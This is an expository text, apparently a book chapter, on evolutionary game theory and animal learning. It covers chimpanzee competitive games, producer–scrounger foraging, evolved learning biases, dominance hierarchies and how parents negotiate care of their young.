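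Across the three games, the Mismatchers were predicted to go right with frequencies of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, and they did so with frequencies of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.79. The Matchers went right about half the time. Martin and colleagues also tested 16 students in Japan and 12 men from a village in Guinea on the third game. The people missed the predicted frequencies by an average of about 0.13, and the chimpanzees by 0.02. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but the difference remained when counting only their first 400 rounds.

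To find out how the players chose, the researchers fitted a model in which a player keeps a running belief *b* about how likely its opponent is to go right. After each round,

new *b* = *b* + *η*(*c* − *b*),

where *c* is 1 if the opponent went right and 0 if it went left, and *η* is the learning rate. With *η* = 0.1, a player that thought both sides equally likely would raise its belief from 0.50 to 0.55 after seeing its opponent go right. The estimated learning rate was higher in the chimpanzees than in the people. For this comparison, the researchers left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal had chosen one side nearly all the time.

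The model does not explain how the Mismatchers arrived at 79 per cent. It also gives each player a separate bias towards the right-hand side in each role. The researchers set these biases to fit the data, and a bias set this way can reproduce a high frequency of right-hand choices whatever caused it. The chimpanzees also responded to their opponents' recent moves, whereas an animal playing the equilibrium mixture would ignore them, because both sides would reward it equally. Their average frequencies could have come from two animals that kept adjusting to each other, with neither using the equilibrium mixture on any particular round.

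Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be better than people at such competitive games because competition matters more in their societies and they practise it from an early age. Six animals that already had experience of laboratory tasks are limited evidence for that claim. Still, the results show that animals can come very close to an equilibrium in a game their ancestors cannot have played in this form.

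### Different rules at the same frequency

Equal payoffs do not quite fit the definition of equilibrium in a small flock, although they are the usual sign that a group has reached it. In the earlier example of ten birds, each bird gets six items an hour when seven are scroungers. If one scrounger became a producer, it would get 6.3, because only six scroungers would be left to share its discoveries. With six scroungers, no bird can gain by switching, even though scroungers earn 9.1 and producers 6.3. Birds that compare the average payoffs of the two tactics would therefore push the flock towards seven scroungers, while birds that could work out the effect of their own switch would stop at six. An experimenter would need very precise counts to tell these flocks apart.

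As with Perepelitsa's learners, individuals can behave differently from the group average. In Afshar's model, groups of eight learners reached a steady overall level of scrounging while some individuals mostly joined and others mostly searched. Birds could also reach that level if they began with an inherited bias towards one tactic. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) found in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* that such a bias can readily evolve in learners.

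Recording each animal's choices in order would narrow down the possibilities, especially just after the experimenter has changed the payoffs. A bird that learns from its own rewards should change only after using a tactic and being disappointed, whereas one that responds to hunger should change even if it has not tried the alternative. Harper's trials with heavier bread show how much it matters when the animals are observed. If he had counted the ducks only after six and a half minutes, he would have found about 11 at the poorer site whether the sites differed in the weight of the bread or the rate of throwing, and he would have missed the three minutes in which the throwing rate misled the ducks.

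## What evolves when learners interact with learners

The two people who threw bread to Harper's ducks kept to their schedule whatever the ducks did. A rival or flock-mate, however, may also be learning, and then an animal's habits affect which of its actions are rewarded later. Harley left this out when he argued that learning leads to the ESS, but more recent models include it and let the learning rules evolve.

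### One stubborn animal and four learners

McNamara and colleagues begin with an example in which five animals repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B. In each round, an animal's payoff is the number of others that took the opposite action, so the less common action gives a higher payoff.

If no animal learns and each inherits a fixed probability of choosing B, the ESS is to choose each action half the time. On average, two of the other four animals then take the opposite action, so each animal earns 2. A rare mutant with any other probability also earns 2, so only the tie-break stops it from spreading.

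Now let four of the animals learn, while the fifth always chooses B. Write *p* for the probability that a learner chooses B once its behaviour has settled. A learner that chooses A earns 1 from the stubborn animal and an average of 3*p* from the three other learners. If it chooses B, it earns nothing from the stubborn animal and 3(1 − *p*) from the other learners. The learners stop changing when the two actions pay the same:

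3*p* + 1 = 3(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 1/3. Each learner therefore chooses A two thirds of the time, and the stubborn animal earns 4 × 2/3 = 8/3. The learners still earn 2 each.

A less extreme mutant also gains. By the same steps, an animal that chooses B with a fixed probability *q* earns

2 + (8/3)(*q* − ½)²,

which is lowest when *q* is one half. Among these learners, the ESS of the original game is the least profitable fixed strategy an animal could have.

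This is a serious problem for Harley's argument. A group of only these learners would play the ESS frequencies on average, as he predicted, yet a mutant that learns nothing can invade. Each choice an animal makes brings it a payoff now and changes what the others will do later. The learners respond only to the immediate payoff. The mutant has no more foresight than they do, but it inherits a fixed habit, and the later benefits of that habit add to its number of offspring.

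The example assumes that learners end up with equal payoffs from both actions. McNamara and colleagues also simulated groups of ten with explicit learning rules, and again a mutant that chose between the actions with a fixed probability did worst when that probability was one half.

### The better role in a small group

The two actions in that example are interchangeable, but in many games one role is better than the other. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) showed that in small groups this inequality can exist even at equilibrium. Suppose five Hawks and five Doves play Hawk–Dove for a prize of 2 with an injury cost of 4. A Hawk averages 0.67 and a Dove 0.44. A Dove that switched to Hawk would get only 0.33, because there would then be six Hawks. No animal gains by switching alone, but the Hawks do better, as scroungers did in the flock of ten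 birds.

The 2021 paper simulated animals that learn by a simple rule. They usually choose the action with the higher average reward so far and occasionally try the other. Most groups came close to the predicted split between the two actions. Individuals tended to specialise in one action, and those that had learned to play Hawk earned more.

A mutant that overvalued the prize relative to the injury did better than accurate learners. It often attacked when giving way would have been the better choice at the time, and its companions learned to attack less. Economists describe a similar advantage in games where one player commits first and the other has to respond. When the overvaluation could evolve in a population of 15,000, it spread quickly and then levelled off, and it was substantial in small groups. Selection can therefore favour animals that misjudge their rewards over those that judge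 them correctly.

### Inherited bias and selection for difference

The 2024 paper examined biases in two kinds of learning. In action-value learning, an animal estimates the reward from each action separately, as the birds in Afshar's model did, and tends to choose the action with the higher estimate. In actor-critic learning, it has a preference between the actions (the actor) and a single estimate of how much reward to expect overall (the critic). The preference shifts towards an action that brings more reward than expected and away from one that brings less.

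Inherited bias affects these mechanisms at different points. In action-value learning, genes affect how rewarding food seems, depending on how the animal got it. The animal values food from one action at e^*α* times its true value, and food from the other at e^(−*α*) times its true value. In actor-critic learning, genes set a young animal's initial preference, which experience can later reverse.

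McNamara and colleagues first modelled ten animals choosing repeatedly between two identical food patches. An animal on a patch with *n* occupants, including itself, gets 1/(0.5 + *n*/10) units of food, or one unit if the group splits evenly. If the whole population leaned towards one patch, mutants that leaned towards the other would find it less crowded and would spread. Zero bias is therefore convergence stable. But once the population has no bias, a mutant that leans either way does better than the residents, because it commits to one patch earlier and more consistently and its companions learn to go to the other.

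Selection thus leads the population to a point and then favours animals that differ from it (disruptive selection). The invented birds that nested around 1 May had the reverse combination, an ESS that was not convergence stable.

The results were similar in a producer–scrounger game in which the finder ate 2 units alone and shared another 3 with the scroungers. Under action-value learning, the bias evolved until scrounged food seemed about 11 per cent more rewarding than the same food found by searching. Under actor-critic learning, young birds evolved a strong initial preference for scrounging. With the usual logistic formula for turning preferences into choices, they would start by searching only about 6 per cent of the time. Both evolved values were convergence stable, but mutants on either side of each value could invade.

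The outcome depended on how the simulated birds reproduced. With asexual reproduction, the action-value learners evolved into three inherited types: one overvalued scrounged food, one overvalued food it had found, and one had little bias and took whichever role its companions left open. The actor-critic learners evolved into two types, one that began by scrounging and one that was flexible. With sexual reproduction, where the offspring of unlike parents tend to be intermediate, the population stayed in a single cluster around the predicted bias.

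In this model, inherited producer and scrounger types evolve because the other birds learn, so finding such types in the wild would not show that learning had little to do with the difference. McNamara and colleagues expect lasting differences between individuals to be partly inherited and partly learned. This may also be true of the great tits that kept the same feeding roles for three years.

In Hawk–Dove, the bias again evolved to a convergence-stable value, but disruptive selection there was very weak. It became stronger when fighting ability could also evolve. Ability settled at a value that no mutant could improve on when there was no learning, but with learning, weaker fighters could invade because they soon learned to avoid fights and escaped the general reduction in fitness that comes with being strong. Their advantage was much larger if they also started life less inclined to play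 Hawk.

### Learning from actions not taken

Some animals might learn by trial and error from their own rewards alone, while better-informed ones also consider what the other action would have brought, perhaps by watching others. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, let these two kinds of learner compete. As in their 2014 model, payoffs fluctuated and the animals could learn only the average game. Depending on the simulated population, animals either kept the same partner for life or met a new one every round.

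In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates loses 3 and gives its partner 5. Two cooperators gain 2 each, two defectors gain nothing, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector gains 5. The better-informed learner always learns to defect, because it can tell that defecting would have given it a higher payoff whatever its partner did. Two trial-and-error learners that start by cooperating each get a reward of 2 every time, which encourages them to continue. If one is paired with a defector instead, repeatedly losing 3 teaches it to defect too. Trial-and-error learners can therefore cooperate with each other without being exploited for long, somewhat like tit-for-tat players, although the learning rule they inherit is not specific to cooperation.

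The table gives the share of trial-and-error learners at the end of the evolutionary simulations. Each range covers two versions of the learning rate.

| Average game | Initial inclinations | Same partner for life | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | everyone towards cooperating | 98–99% | 5–20% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | everyone towards defecting | 50–98% | 4–48% |
| Hawk–Dove | trial-and-error towards Hawk, informed towards Dove | 97–98% | 11–18% |
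| Hawk–Dove | trial-and-error towards Dove, informed towards Hawk | 1% | 5–7% |
| Coordination (both gain by matching) | everyone towards the same action | 27–56% | 1–6% |

The 50 per cent in the second row is an average over runs in which one rule or the other took over, depending on which was common at the start. In Hawk–Dove with a lifelong partner, the learner initially more inclined to attack won, because its partner learned to give way.

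With a new partner every round, the better-informed learners usually dominated. An animal then has no lasting effect on any one partner, so the best it can do is respond to the population's average behaviour, which is the situation Harley assumed. Having more information was a disadvantage only in some lasting relationships, even though the model included no penalty for the extra mental work. That disadvantage also depended on animals having enough time to learn and enough sensitivity to rewards. Trial-and-error learners lost their advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma when lives were short and responses to reward were weak, because they were too slow to stop cooperating with defectors.

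The result also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale, which affected Harley's rule too. Suppose we add 4 to every payoff. Defecting is still better by the same amount, but an exploited cooperator now gains 1 instead of losing 3. Under Dridi and Lehmann's equations, a trial-and-error learner that starts by cooperating 85 per cent of the time would then keep cooperating with a constant defector, because each round brings a small reward. Whether trial and error protects an animal from exploitation therefore depends on whether an unreturned favour feels like a loss or a small gain. This may be relevant to the rats that cooperated fairly often in an experiment with tail pinches, though their partner followed tit-for-tat and did not learn.

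### Rules that count the partner's payoff

Trial-and-error learners succeed in the lasting Prisoner's Dilemma because they do well with each other. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, looked for a rule that would also do well with a selfish partner. In their model, an individual inherits a learning rule and uses it to learn a response rule, which sets its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such response rule.

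A selfish learner tries small random changes to its response rule and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Under the competing learning rule, "fairness-mediated team learning", the learner mostly keeps changes that raise the partners' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

McAvoy and colleagues tested both rules in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Starting from random response rules, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs, and most pairs ended up defecting. When one of the two used the fairness rule, most pairs ended up cooperating.

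The fairness rule can lead a pair out of mutual defection. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness learner accepts changes that raise the total and starts to cooperate occasionally. If its partner exploits this, their payoffs become unequal, and the fairness learner then accepts changes that make them more equal, such as cooperating less after the partner has defected. These changes can make cooperation more profitable than defection for the selfish partner, which then learns to cooperate.

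McAvoy and colleagues put the payoffs into the replicator equation to find out which learning rule would spread. Selfish learning won when fitness was based on payoffs after fewer than about 20 opportunities for the players to change their response rules. After slightly more, the outcome depended on which learning rule was more common at the start. From about 60 onwards, the fairness rule took over even from a small initial share. A selfish learner always earned at least as much as a partner that used the fairness rule, but fairness learners could still invade because they earned more with a selfish partner than two selfish learners earned with each other.

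With enough time to learn, the fairness rule won in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma studied and in the stag hunt, where cooperation is best if the partner also cooperates but risky otherwise. It also won in snowdrift games where mutual cooperation gave higher payoffs than taking turns to defect. Selfish learning could survive in snowdrift games where taking turns gave higher payoffs, and in the "hero game", where both players gain if one departs from mutual cooperation. Selfish learners tended to reach efficient outcomes in these games. One partner might get more than the other, but selection in the model depended only on average payoffs. The standard Hawk–Dove game has the same payoff order as the snowdrift game, with Hawk corresponding to defection. It lies exactly on the boundary between the two kinds of snowdrift game, because two Doves get the same total payoff as a Hawk and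 a Dove.

Selfish learning is unstable in most of these games, but the model does not show that we should expect the fairness rule to replace it. McAvoy and colleagues tested only one main competitor to selfish learning and adjusted its tolerance of inequality to suit each game, although a single setting gave similar results. Learners that cared only about the total payoff were exploited, and those that cared only about equality often ended up with equal but low payoffs. The fairness rule also requires an animal to notice whether its partner is doing better or worse, a more demanding ability than any in the foraging models.

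The supporting evidence comes from an earlier experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed, in which biology students played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against one of several computer programs without knowing that their opponent was a program. Against two of the programs, a student would have earned most by always cooperating, but one was generous and the other would have kept most of the benefit. Cooperation started at about 31 per cent with both, then rose to 85 per cent against the generous program but only to 33 per cent against the other. The difference disappeared in a version where people knew they were playing a computer. Purely selfish learning would have raised cooperation against both programs, so it does not explain the students' behaviour.

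### When imprecise learning pays

Rather than changing what a learner values, selection might change how reliably it chooses the better action. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, modelled two players that meet repeatedly. At each step, one of them compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned, and switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)),

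where *d* is the gain from switching and *β* is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. If *β* is zero, the player in effect tosses a coin. If *β* is very large, it switches whenever it would gain and almost never otherwise.

One might expect selection to keep increasing *β*, but it did not in a snowdrift game with the following payoffs.

| | partner cooperates | partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 1 | 0.1 |
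| defect | 1.5 | 0 |

At equilibrium, one player cooperates and the other defects, and the defector does much better. Suppose an erratic player with a sensitivity of 2 meets a precise one with a sensitivity of 16. When the erratic player is the lone cooperator, it would lose only 0.1 by defecting, and it makes this mistake 45 per cent of the times it reconsiders. The precise player makes it 17 per cent of the time in the same role. Once both are defecting, the precise player has an 83 per cent chance of switching to cooperation when it reconsiders, which leaves the erratic player in the better role. The erratic player also makes mistakes in the better role, but less often, because it would lose more by them.

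The switching probabilities give these long-run averages for the player on the left.

| | partner's sensitivity 2 | partner's sensitivity 16 |
|---|---|---|
| sensitivity 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| sensitivity 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A learner does only about 0.01 better by being precise when its partner is erratic, or erratic when its partner is precise. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve from zero in this game, it rose to 5.58 and stopped, and neither more nor less precise mutants could invade. The model did not penalize precision, so saving mental effort cannot explain the result.

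Other games had different outcomes. In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, sensitivity kept rising, and average payoffs fell as the players became better at defecting. In one stag hunt, sensitivity rose to 3.01, and the population then split into players that chose almost at random and players that nearly always played the best response.

In snowdrift games, sensitivity stopped increasing at a finite value whenever a player lost less by leaving the worse role than by leaving the better one. We can apply this condition to Hawk–Dove, where a Dove that switches to Hawk against a Hawk loses (*C* − *V*)/2 and a Hawk that switches to Dove against a Dove loses *V*/2. The first loss is smaller when the prize, *V*, is worth more than half the cost of injury, *C*. If *C* is 10, a prize of 8 would therefore favour imprecise learning, while a prize of 4 would favour ever greater precision.

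Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules. The details differed a good deal, but with each rule sensitivity stopped rising in some games, most often those with more than one equilibrium. An animal that seems to learn poorly in a laboratory test could therefore have a rule that helps it get the better role against its usual rivals. Showing this would require evidence about the game the animal plays in the wild.

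### Winners, losers and dominance

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight becomes more likely to win the next one, even against a stranger, and a loser becomes more likely to lose again. These winner and loser effects can help produce a dominance hierarchy, an order of rank that settles later disputes without a fight. Some models take the effects as given. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022), for example, examines how far such self-reinforcing outcomes can arrange a group in a single line of rank. This approach does not explain why an animal that has lost to one opponent should retreat from a different one, which may be weaker.

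Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, derived the effects from learning. Their simulated animals lived in groups of eight and met in pairs, and in each round of a contest an animal either attacked or submitted. They learned by an actor-critic rule from rewards and penalties that depended on relative fighting ability. An animal's inclination to attack a particular opponent was the sum of three parts:

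The learner weights what it has learned about opponents in general by *f* and what it has learned about this opponent by 1 − *f*, then adds its response to the opponent's apparent strength.

The animal inherits *f*, the degree to which it generalises from one rival to others. If *f* is zero, a defeat affects its behaviour only towards the rival that beat it. If *f* is larger, the defeat also makes it more submissive towards strangers, which is called a loser effect. Generalising can be sensible, because a defeat gives an animal information about its own strength as well as its rival's.

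Fighting made the animals weaker in later fights and more likely to die before breeding. Leimar and Bshary varied how much of a group's reproduction depended on rank and how much of that share went to the top animals. In every case, the animals evolved learning rules that produced hierarchies, and most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. Stronger fighters generally ranked higher, with average correlations of 0.75 to 0.89 between rank and fighting ability. When fighting did the animals no harm, they never stopped fighting and no hierarchy formed.

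To measure winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary then matched each survivor with an inexperienced stranger of equal strength. Formerly high-ranking animals tended to win and low-ranking ones to lose, and the loser effects were much stronger. Loser effects were strongest when most reproduction did not depend on rank and the rest went entirely to the top animal. A weak animal then has little chance of reaching the top, but it can still breed if it avoids injury. They call this an opt-out loser effect. When the benefits of rank increased steadily from bottom to top, low-ranking animals had more reason to compete, and loser effects were weaker.

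Generalising helped O'Connor's simulated learners when time was short, and here it also protects weak animals from fights they would probably lose. Leimar and McNamara note that winner and loser effects are common but not universal. Biologists could therefore test this explanation by checking whether the effects are strongest in species where low-ranking animals can still breed. The test would need records of how low-ranking animals behave and how many offspring they have. Field studies provide good evidence that high rank helps reproduction, but Leimar and Bshary found that these studies contain too little information about low-ranking animals.

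### Group size, choice of rules and evidence

An animal can gain by influencing other learners only if its behaviour makes a noticeable difference to them. In the five-animal example, stubbornness raised the stubborn animal's payoff by a third. By the same calculation, the gain is an eighth among nine learners and about 1 per cent among 99. McNamara and colleagues likewise found that disruptive selection weakens as groups grow. The group must also stay together long enough for its members to learn and for the animal influencing them to benefit.

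Two learners that interact can still reach the ESS. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025), two reinforcement learners played the Sir Philip Sidney game, and in most cases they learned the strategies that an ESS analysis predicts. But learners that reach the ESS together may be exploitable by a mutant with a different rule, as the four learners were.

The choice of competing rules also matters because a learning rule, like an ESS, is stable only against the alternatives the modeller has listed. Dridi and Lehmann (2014) showed that Harley's rule, the linear operator and even tit-for-tat are special cases of one set of equations with different parameter values. They used these equations to model two kinds of learner that searched for food while scroungers followed them. Which kind survived depended on how readily each explored, but exploring more was not consistently better or worse. If changing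 one parameter can reverse the outcome, a contest between two chosen rules is weak evidence about which rule a species will have.

Direct tests are scarce. Experiments with finches and sparrows show that birds learn which feeding role to use, but not that selection has biased their learning because their companions also learn. An experimenter could at least test the first step by training a bird always to scrounge and comparing how it does in a small flock and a large one. If the models are right, its companions should learn to search more, and the bird should gain more from always scrounging when the flock is small.

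## Rules for responding to a partner: negotiation over parental care

If one bird in a flock always scrounged, its companions would have to learn to search more, but two parents feeding the same brood could adjust to each other without learning if each inherited a rule for responding to its partner. Both parents gain from every chick that survives, but working harder lowers a parent's own chance of surviving or breeding again, so each does better if the other does more of the work.

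### Two fixed efforts

In 1985 Alasdair Houston and Nick Davies modelled this conflict as a game in which each parent inherits a fixed level of effort that does not depend on what its partner does. Such a fixed effort is commonly called a sealed bid, as in *Flexible females* (2024), a study of burying beetles.

Taylor and Day (2003), in *Stability in negotiation games and the emergence of cooperation*, wrote the payoffs in a convenient form. A parent that gives *x* while its partner gives *y* has fitness

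*B*(*x* + *y*) − *K*(*x*),

where *B* is the benefit from the total care and *K* is what the parent's own share costs it. In their main example, *B* is *z*/(1 + *z*) for a total of *z*, so each extra unit of care helps the young less than the one before, and *K* is *x*², so each extra unit costs the parent more. At equilibrium, a little more care would cost a parent exactly what it gained:

1/(1 + 2*x*)² = 2*x*,

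which gives an effort of about 0.233 each. The two parents would both have higher fitness if each gave 0.348. They fall short because a parent bears the whole cost of its extra work and its partner gets the same benefit for nothing.

### From an effort to a rule

Real parents make many feeding trips and can partly see what their partner is doing. McNamara, Gasson and Houston (1999), in *Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games*, therefore replaced a single choice of effort with a series of interactions in which the parents negotiate their efforts. They argued that evolutionary game theory needed fundamental remodelling. As Alger (2023) describes the model in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, the animals are still programmed, but with a rule for responding to each other, and their efforts converge to levels that they then maintain.

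The simplest such rule is a straight line,

*x* = *r* − *ky*.

A parent gives *r* if its partner gives nothing, and cuts its effort by *k* for each unit its partner provides. If both parents have *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, and one starts by offering 1, the other offers 0.5. The first then drops to 0.75, the second rises to 0.625, and the next two offers are 0.688 and 0.656. Each change is half the size of the last. The offers settle where *x* = 1 − 0.5*x*, so each parent gives two thirds of a unit.

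If one parent is in poor condition, with an *r* of 0.8, the pair settles at 0.4 from the weak parent and 0.8 from the healthy one. The weak parent's effort falls by 0.27, more than the 0.2 by which its rule changed, because it also responds to its partner's extra work by doing less. The partner makes up half of the shortfall, which biologists call partial compensation, and the young receive 1.2 units instead of 1.33. If *k* were 1, the partner would make up the whole shortfall, so a parent would benefit from working less because its chicks would lose no care.

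### How compensation can leave the young with less

Compensation helps a brood when one parent falters. Over many generations it can have the opposite effect, because it makes holding back cheaper. If a parent gives one unit less and its partner's effort is fixed, the young lose one unit. If the partner compensates by half, they lose only half a unit, while the parent saves just as much as before. Selection then favours giving less. In Taylor and Day's model the equilibrium condition becomes

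(1 − *k*)*B*′ = *K*′,

where *B*′ and *K*′ are the benefit and cost of a little more care. With their example payoffs, the condition gives the following amounts.

| | Care from each parent | Total for the young |
|---|---|---|
| Both match half of any change (*k* = −0.5) | 0.296 | 0.592 |
| Both have fixed efforts (*k* = 0) | 0.233 | 0.466 |
| Both compensate for half of any change (*k* = 0.5) | 0.149 | 0.297 |
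| One parent alone | 0.297 | 0.297 |

Two parents that compensate by half give their young no more than a single parent would. With a larger *k* they would give less, and the young would be better off if one parent left. McNamara, Houston and two colleagues argued in 2003 that negotiation could sometimes have this result.

A negative *k* has the opposite effect. If a parent works harder when its partner does and eases off when its partner does, a partner that holds back reduces the care the young get from both parents, so selection favours more care than it would with fixed efforts. Whether parents evolve to give more or less care than with fixed efforts therefore depends on which value of *k* evolves.

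### Too many stable rules

The 1999 paper concluded that only one rule is evolutionarily stable, and that it leads to less care than fixed efforts do. Taylor and Day called this incorrect. For every *k* between −1 and 1, they found a value of *r* at which no mutant rule does better than the residents' rule. The first three rows of the table above come from this continuum, which runs from very little care to nearly the best amount for the pair.

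None of these rules is an ESS in the strict sense, for the same reason that Retaliator is not. Suppose everyone gives two thirds because everyone has *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. A mutant that always gives two thirds, whatever its partner does, behaves like the residents. So does a mutant with *r* = 1/3 and *k* = −0.5. The three rules produce different behavior only when a partner gives some other amount. If a partner gives 0.4, for example, the resident gives 0.8, the first mutant gives 0.67, and the second gives 0.53. Selection cannot act on these differences in a population where everyone gives two thirds.

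Taylor and Day left out differences in quality between parents, which the 1999 paper had considered. If some partners are weak and others strong, a parent's *k* affects its behaviour in almost every pairing, and rules that do equally well against one standard partner no longer do so. Their objection is therefore strongest for a population of identical parents.

Taylor and Day also simulated 45,000 individuals with varied rules, each meeting one random partner per generation. The populations often evolved towards more care than fixed efforts would have produced. To explain this, they argued that a mutant with a more cooperative rule may do about as well as the residents when it meets a resident, and better when it meets another mutant. More selfish mutants can also spread, but they do so by harming the residents even more than they harm themselves. Taylor and Day suggested that this harm helps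 the cooperative rules spread, because they lose little from it. The process requires several rules to be present at once, so a test with a single vanishingly rare mutant would not detect it.

### Bargaining while the chicks wait

In the linear model, parents exchange offers until they agree, and only the final efforts affect anyone's fitness. But chicks need food while their parents negotiate. *Sexual conflict over parental investment in repeated bouts* (Lessells and McNamara, 2012) models parents that negotiate while caring for the brood. They provide care in a series of bouts and decide at the start of each how much to give, based on the chicks' weight. Since this weight reflects all the care the chicks have had so far, a parent responds to its partner without having to watch it.

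Lessells and McNamara compared parents that cared together for the whole brood with parents that each cared alone for part of it. Parents caring together gave less care in the first bout, more in the last and less overall, and both they and their young had lower fitness. A parent that holds back early leaves a lighter brood, and its partner will do some of the work of making up the weight. A parent cannot shift work this way in the last bout, because no care follows. Negotiation reduced care even though neither sex varied in quality, so the result does not depend on parents needing to assess their partners' quality.

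### Six outcomes from the same start

Zheng, Weissing and Baldan (2025), in *The evolution of negotiation strategies diversifies parental cooperation*, dropped the search for an equilibrium and simulated the whole process. Their population has 500 birds. Each season, males and females pair at random, and each pair has five young and feeds them for 100 one-hour periods. At the start of an hour, a parent sets its feeding rate by the rule

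rate = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*y* − *α*))),

where *y* is the rate at which its partner actually fed the young in the previous hour. The result always lies between 0 and 1 feed per minute. Two inherited numbers set the shape of the curve. *α* is the partner's rate that makes a parent feed at half its maximum, and *β* sets how strongly, and in which direction, it responds. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 2, a parent whose partner drops from 0.5 to 0.3 feeds a minute drops to 0.40 itself. With *β* = −2, it rises to 0.60. A positive *β* therefore means matching and a negative one means compensation, the reverse of the sign of *k*.

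Every bird carries one pair of these numbers to use if it is male and another to use if it is female, so the sexes can evolve different rules. Feeding young lowers a parent's chance of surviving to the next season, from two thirds if it provides no food to about 9 per cent if it feeds them at the maximum rate throughout. A chick's chance of survival rises with the total food it receives.

Zheng and colleagues first ran the model with fixed inherited rates. Every run ended with both sexes feeding about 0.53 times a minute. They then let the response rules evolve, always starting from a population in which parents fed 0.5 times a minute and ignored their partners. More than a thousand runs ended in six different ways, or four counting male and female versions of the same pattern as one. The rates below come from one typical run of each kind.

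| Outcome | Share of runs | Evolved rules | Feeds per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal care | 52% | both sexes match | 0.58 and 0.64 | 1.22 |
| One sex does most of the work | 30% | one matches, one compensates | 0.35 and 1.00 | 1.35 |
| One sex does all of it | 12% | both compensate | 0 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both swing between extremes together | 6% | both compensate | between 0 and 1 | 1.00 |

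Equal care lasted only where both sexes matched their partner's effort. If one parent fed the young less for an hour, by choice or by bad luck, its partner did the same, and both returned to their usual rates within a few exchanges. Parents that matched each other also fed the young more than parents with fixed rates did, the opposite of what the 1999 analysis predicted.

Where only one sex compensated, the other exploited it. The matching sex evolved such a high *α* that it fed the brood only 0.35 times a minute even when its partner fed at the maximum rate. These broods received the most food, but at these feeding rates only about 9 per cent of the compensating sex survive to the next season, compared with about 53 per cent of their partners. The exploiting sex therefore ran short of mates, and the population formed only 140 pairs a season, compared with 230 under equal care. Under the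 model's survival formula, the population raised about a third fewer young in total.

When both sexes compensate, any difference between them tends to grow, because when one parent does less, the other does more, and the first then does less still. If the two sexes have very different values of *α*, one parent ends up doing everything. If the values are similar, both parents see a busy partner and stop, then both see an idle partner and start again. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this odd result may correspond to birds that time their visits to the nest together.

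The 52 per cent is not an estimate for nature, because equal care became much less common when the young needed less food or when the curve relating a parent's work to its survival had a different shape. Equal care was also the least durable pattern. In 100 runs of a million seasons, 20 populations changed pattern, all from equal care to care mainly or only by one sex. If about half of the populations began with equal care, roughly two in five of those lost it, with no change in the environment. Biologists usually explain differences in care between related species by food, climate, predators or the sex ratio. The simulations show that such differences can also arise by chance, but not how often they have.

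### Why the simulation and the mathematics disagree

Earlier analyses treated partial compensation as a condition for stable care by two parents, but in the simulation, compensation destroyed it. Zheng and colleagues are unsure why and suggest four possible reasons.

The mathematical models start from a simple fitness formula, such as Taylor and Day's, which leaves out the shortage of mates that follows when members of one sex die from overwork. In most of these models, bargaining itself doesn't reduce fitness, while in the simulation every hour of bargaining is also an hour of feeding. The simulation also contains more chance. A parent aiming at 0.5 feeds a minute averages 30 an hour but will often make 25 or 35, and its partner responds to the actual number. The simulated birds could inherit only S-shaped curves with two adjustable numbers, while some of the mathematical models allowed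 a wider range of rules.

Of these four assumptions, I think the one about chance matters most, if Taylor and Day's near-ties explain the disagreement. Rules that respond identically to a perfectly steady partner respond differently to one whose feeding varies, so selection can always act on the response. But nobody has yet tested this by changing the four assumptions one at a time. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Taylor and Day's continuum already included matching rules that give the young more care than fixed efforts do, and their simulations tended to move towards those rules. The new simulations contradict only the claim that negotiation must reduce care.

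### Birds with handicapped partners

Experimenters can change how hard one parent works and watch how the other responds. They have clipped feathers or attached small weights to make flying harder, and in some studies they have removed a parent. When one parent does less, a partner with a fixed effort should carry on unchanged, one that compensates should work harder, and one that matches should also do less.

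In *How is sexual conflict over parental care resolved?*, Harrison, Barta and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many such experiments and found that partial compensation was the most common response, although *Turn taking is not restricted by task specialisation* (2021) notes that the results ranged from no compensation to matching. Partial compensation and matching are both evidence against fixed efforts when they happen immediately, but they don't show which response rule parents use. *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care* (2011) points out that the Houston–Davies model and the negotiation model both predict incomplete compensation, although in the Houston–Davies model the adjustment takes place over generations.

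In most experiments, the partner of a weighted bird fed the young more. This is awkward for Zheng and colleagues' model, because if equal care depends on matching, the partner should feed them less. The model does allow one sex to compensate where care is unequal, so it predicts that males and females of the same species will often respond in opposite ways, a difference that an average over both sexes would hide.

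A parent might also compensate without responding to its partner at all. Chicks that get less food from one parent are hungrier, and a bird that inherited the rule "bring more when the chicks beg more" would make up part of the difference. The parents in Lessells and McNamara's model follow a rule of this type. To tell whether a parent is responding to its partner or to the chicks, an experimenter would have to change the partner's work while keeping the chicks equally hungry.

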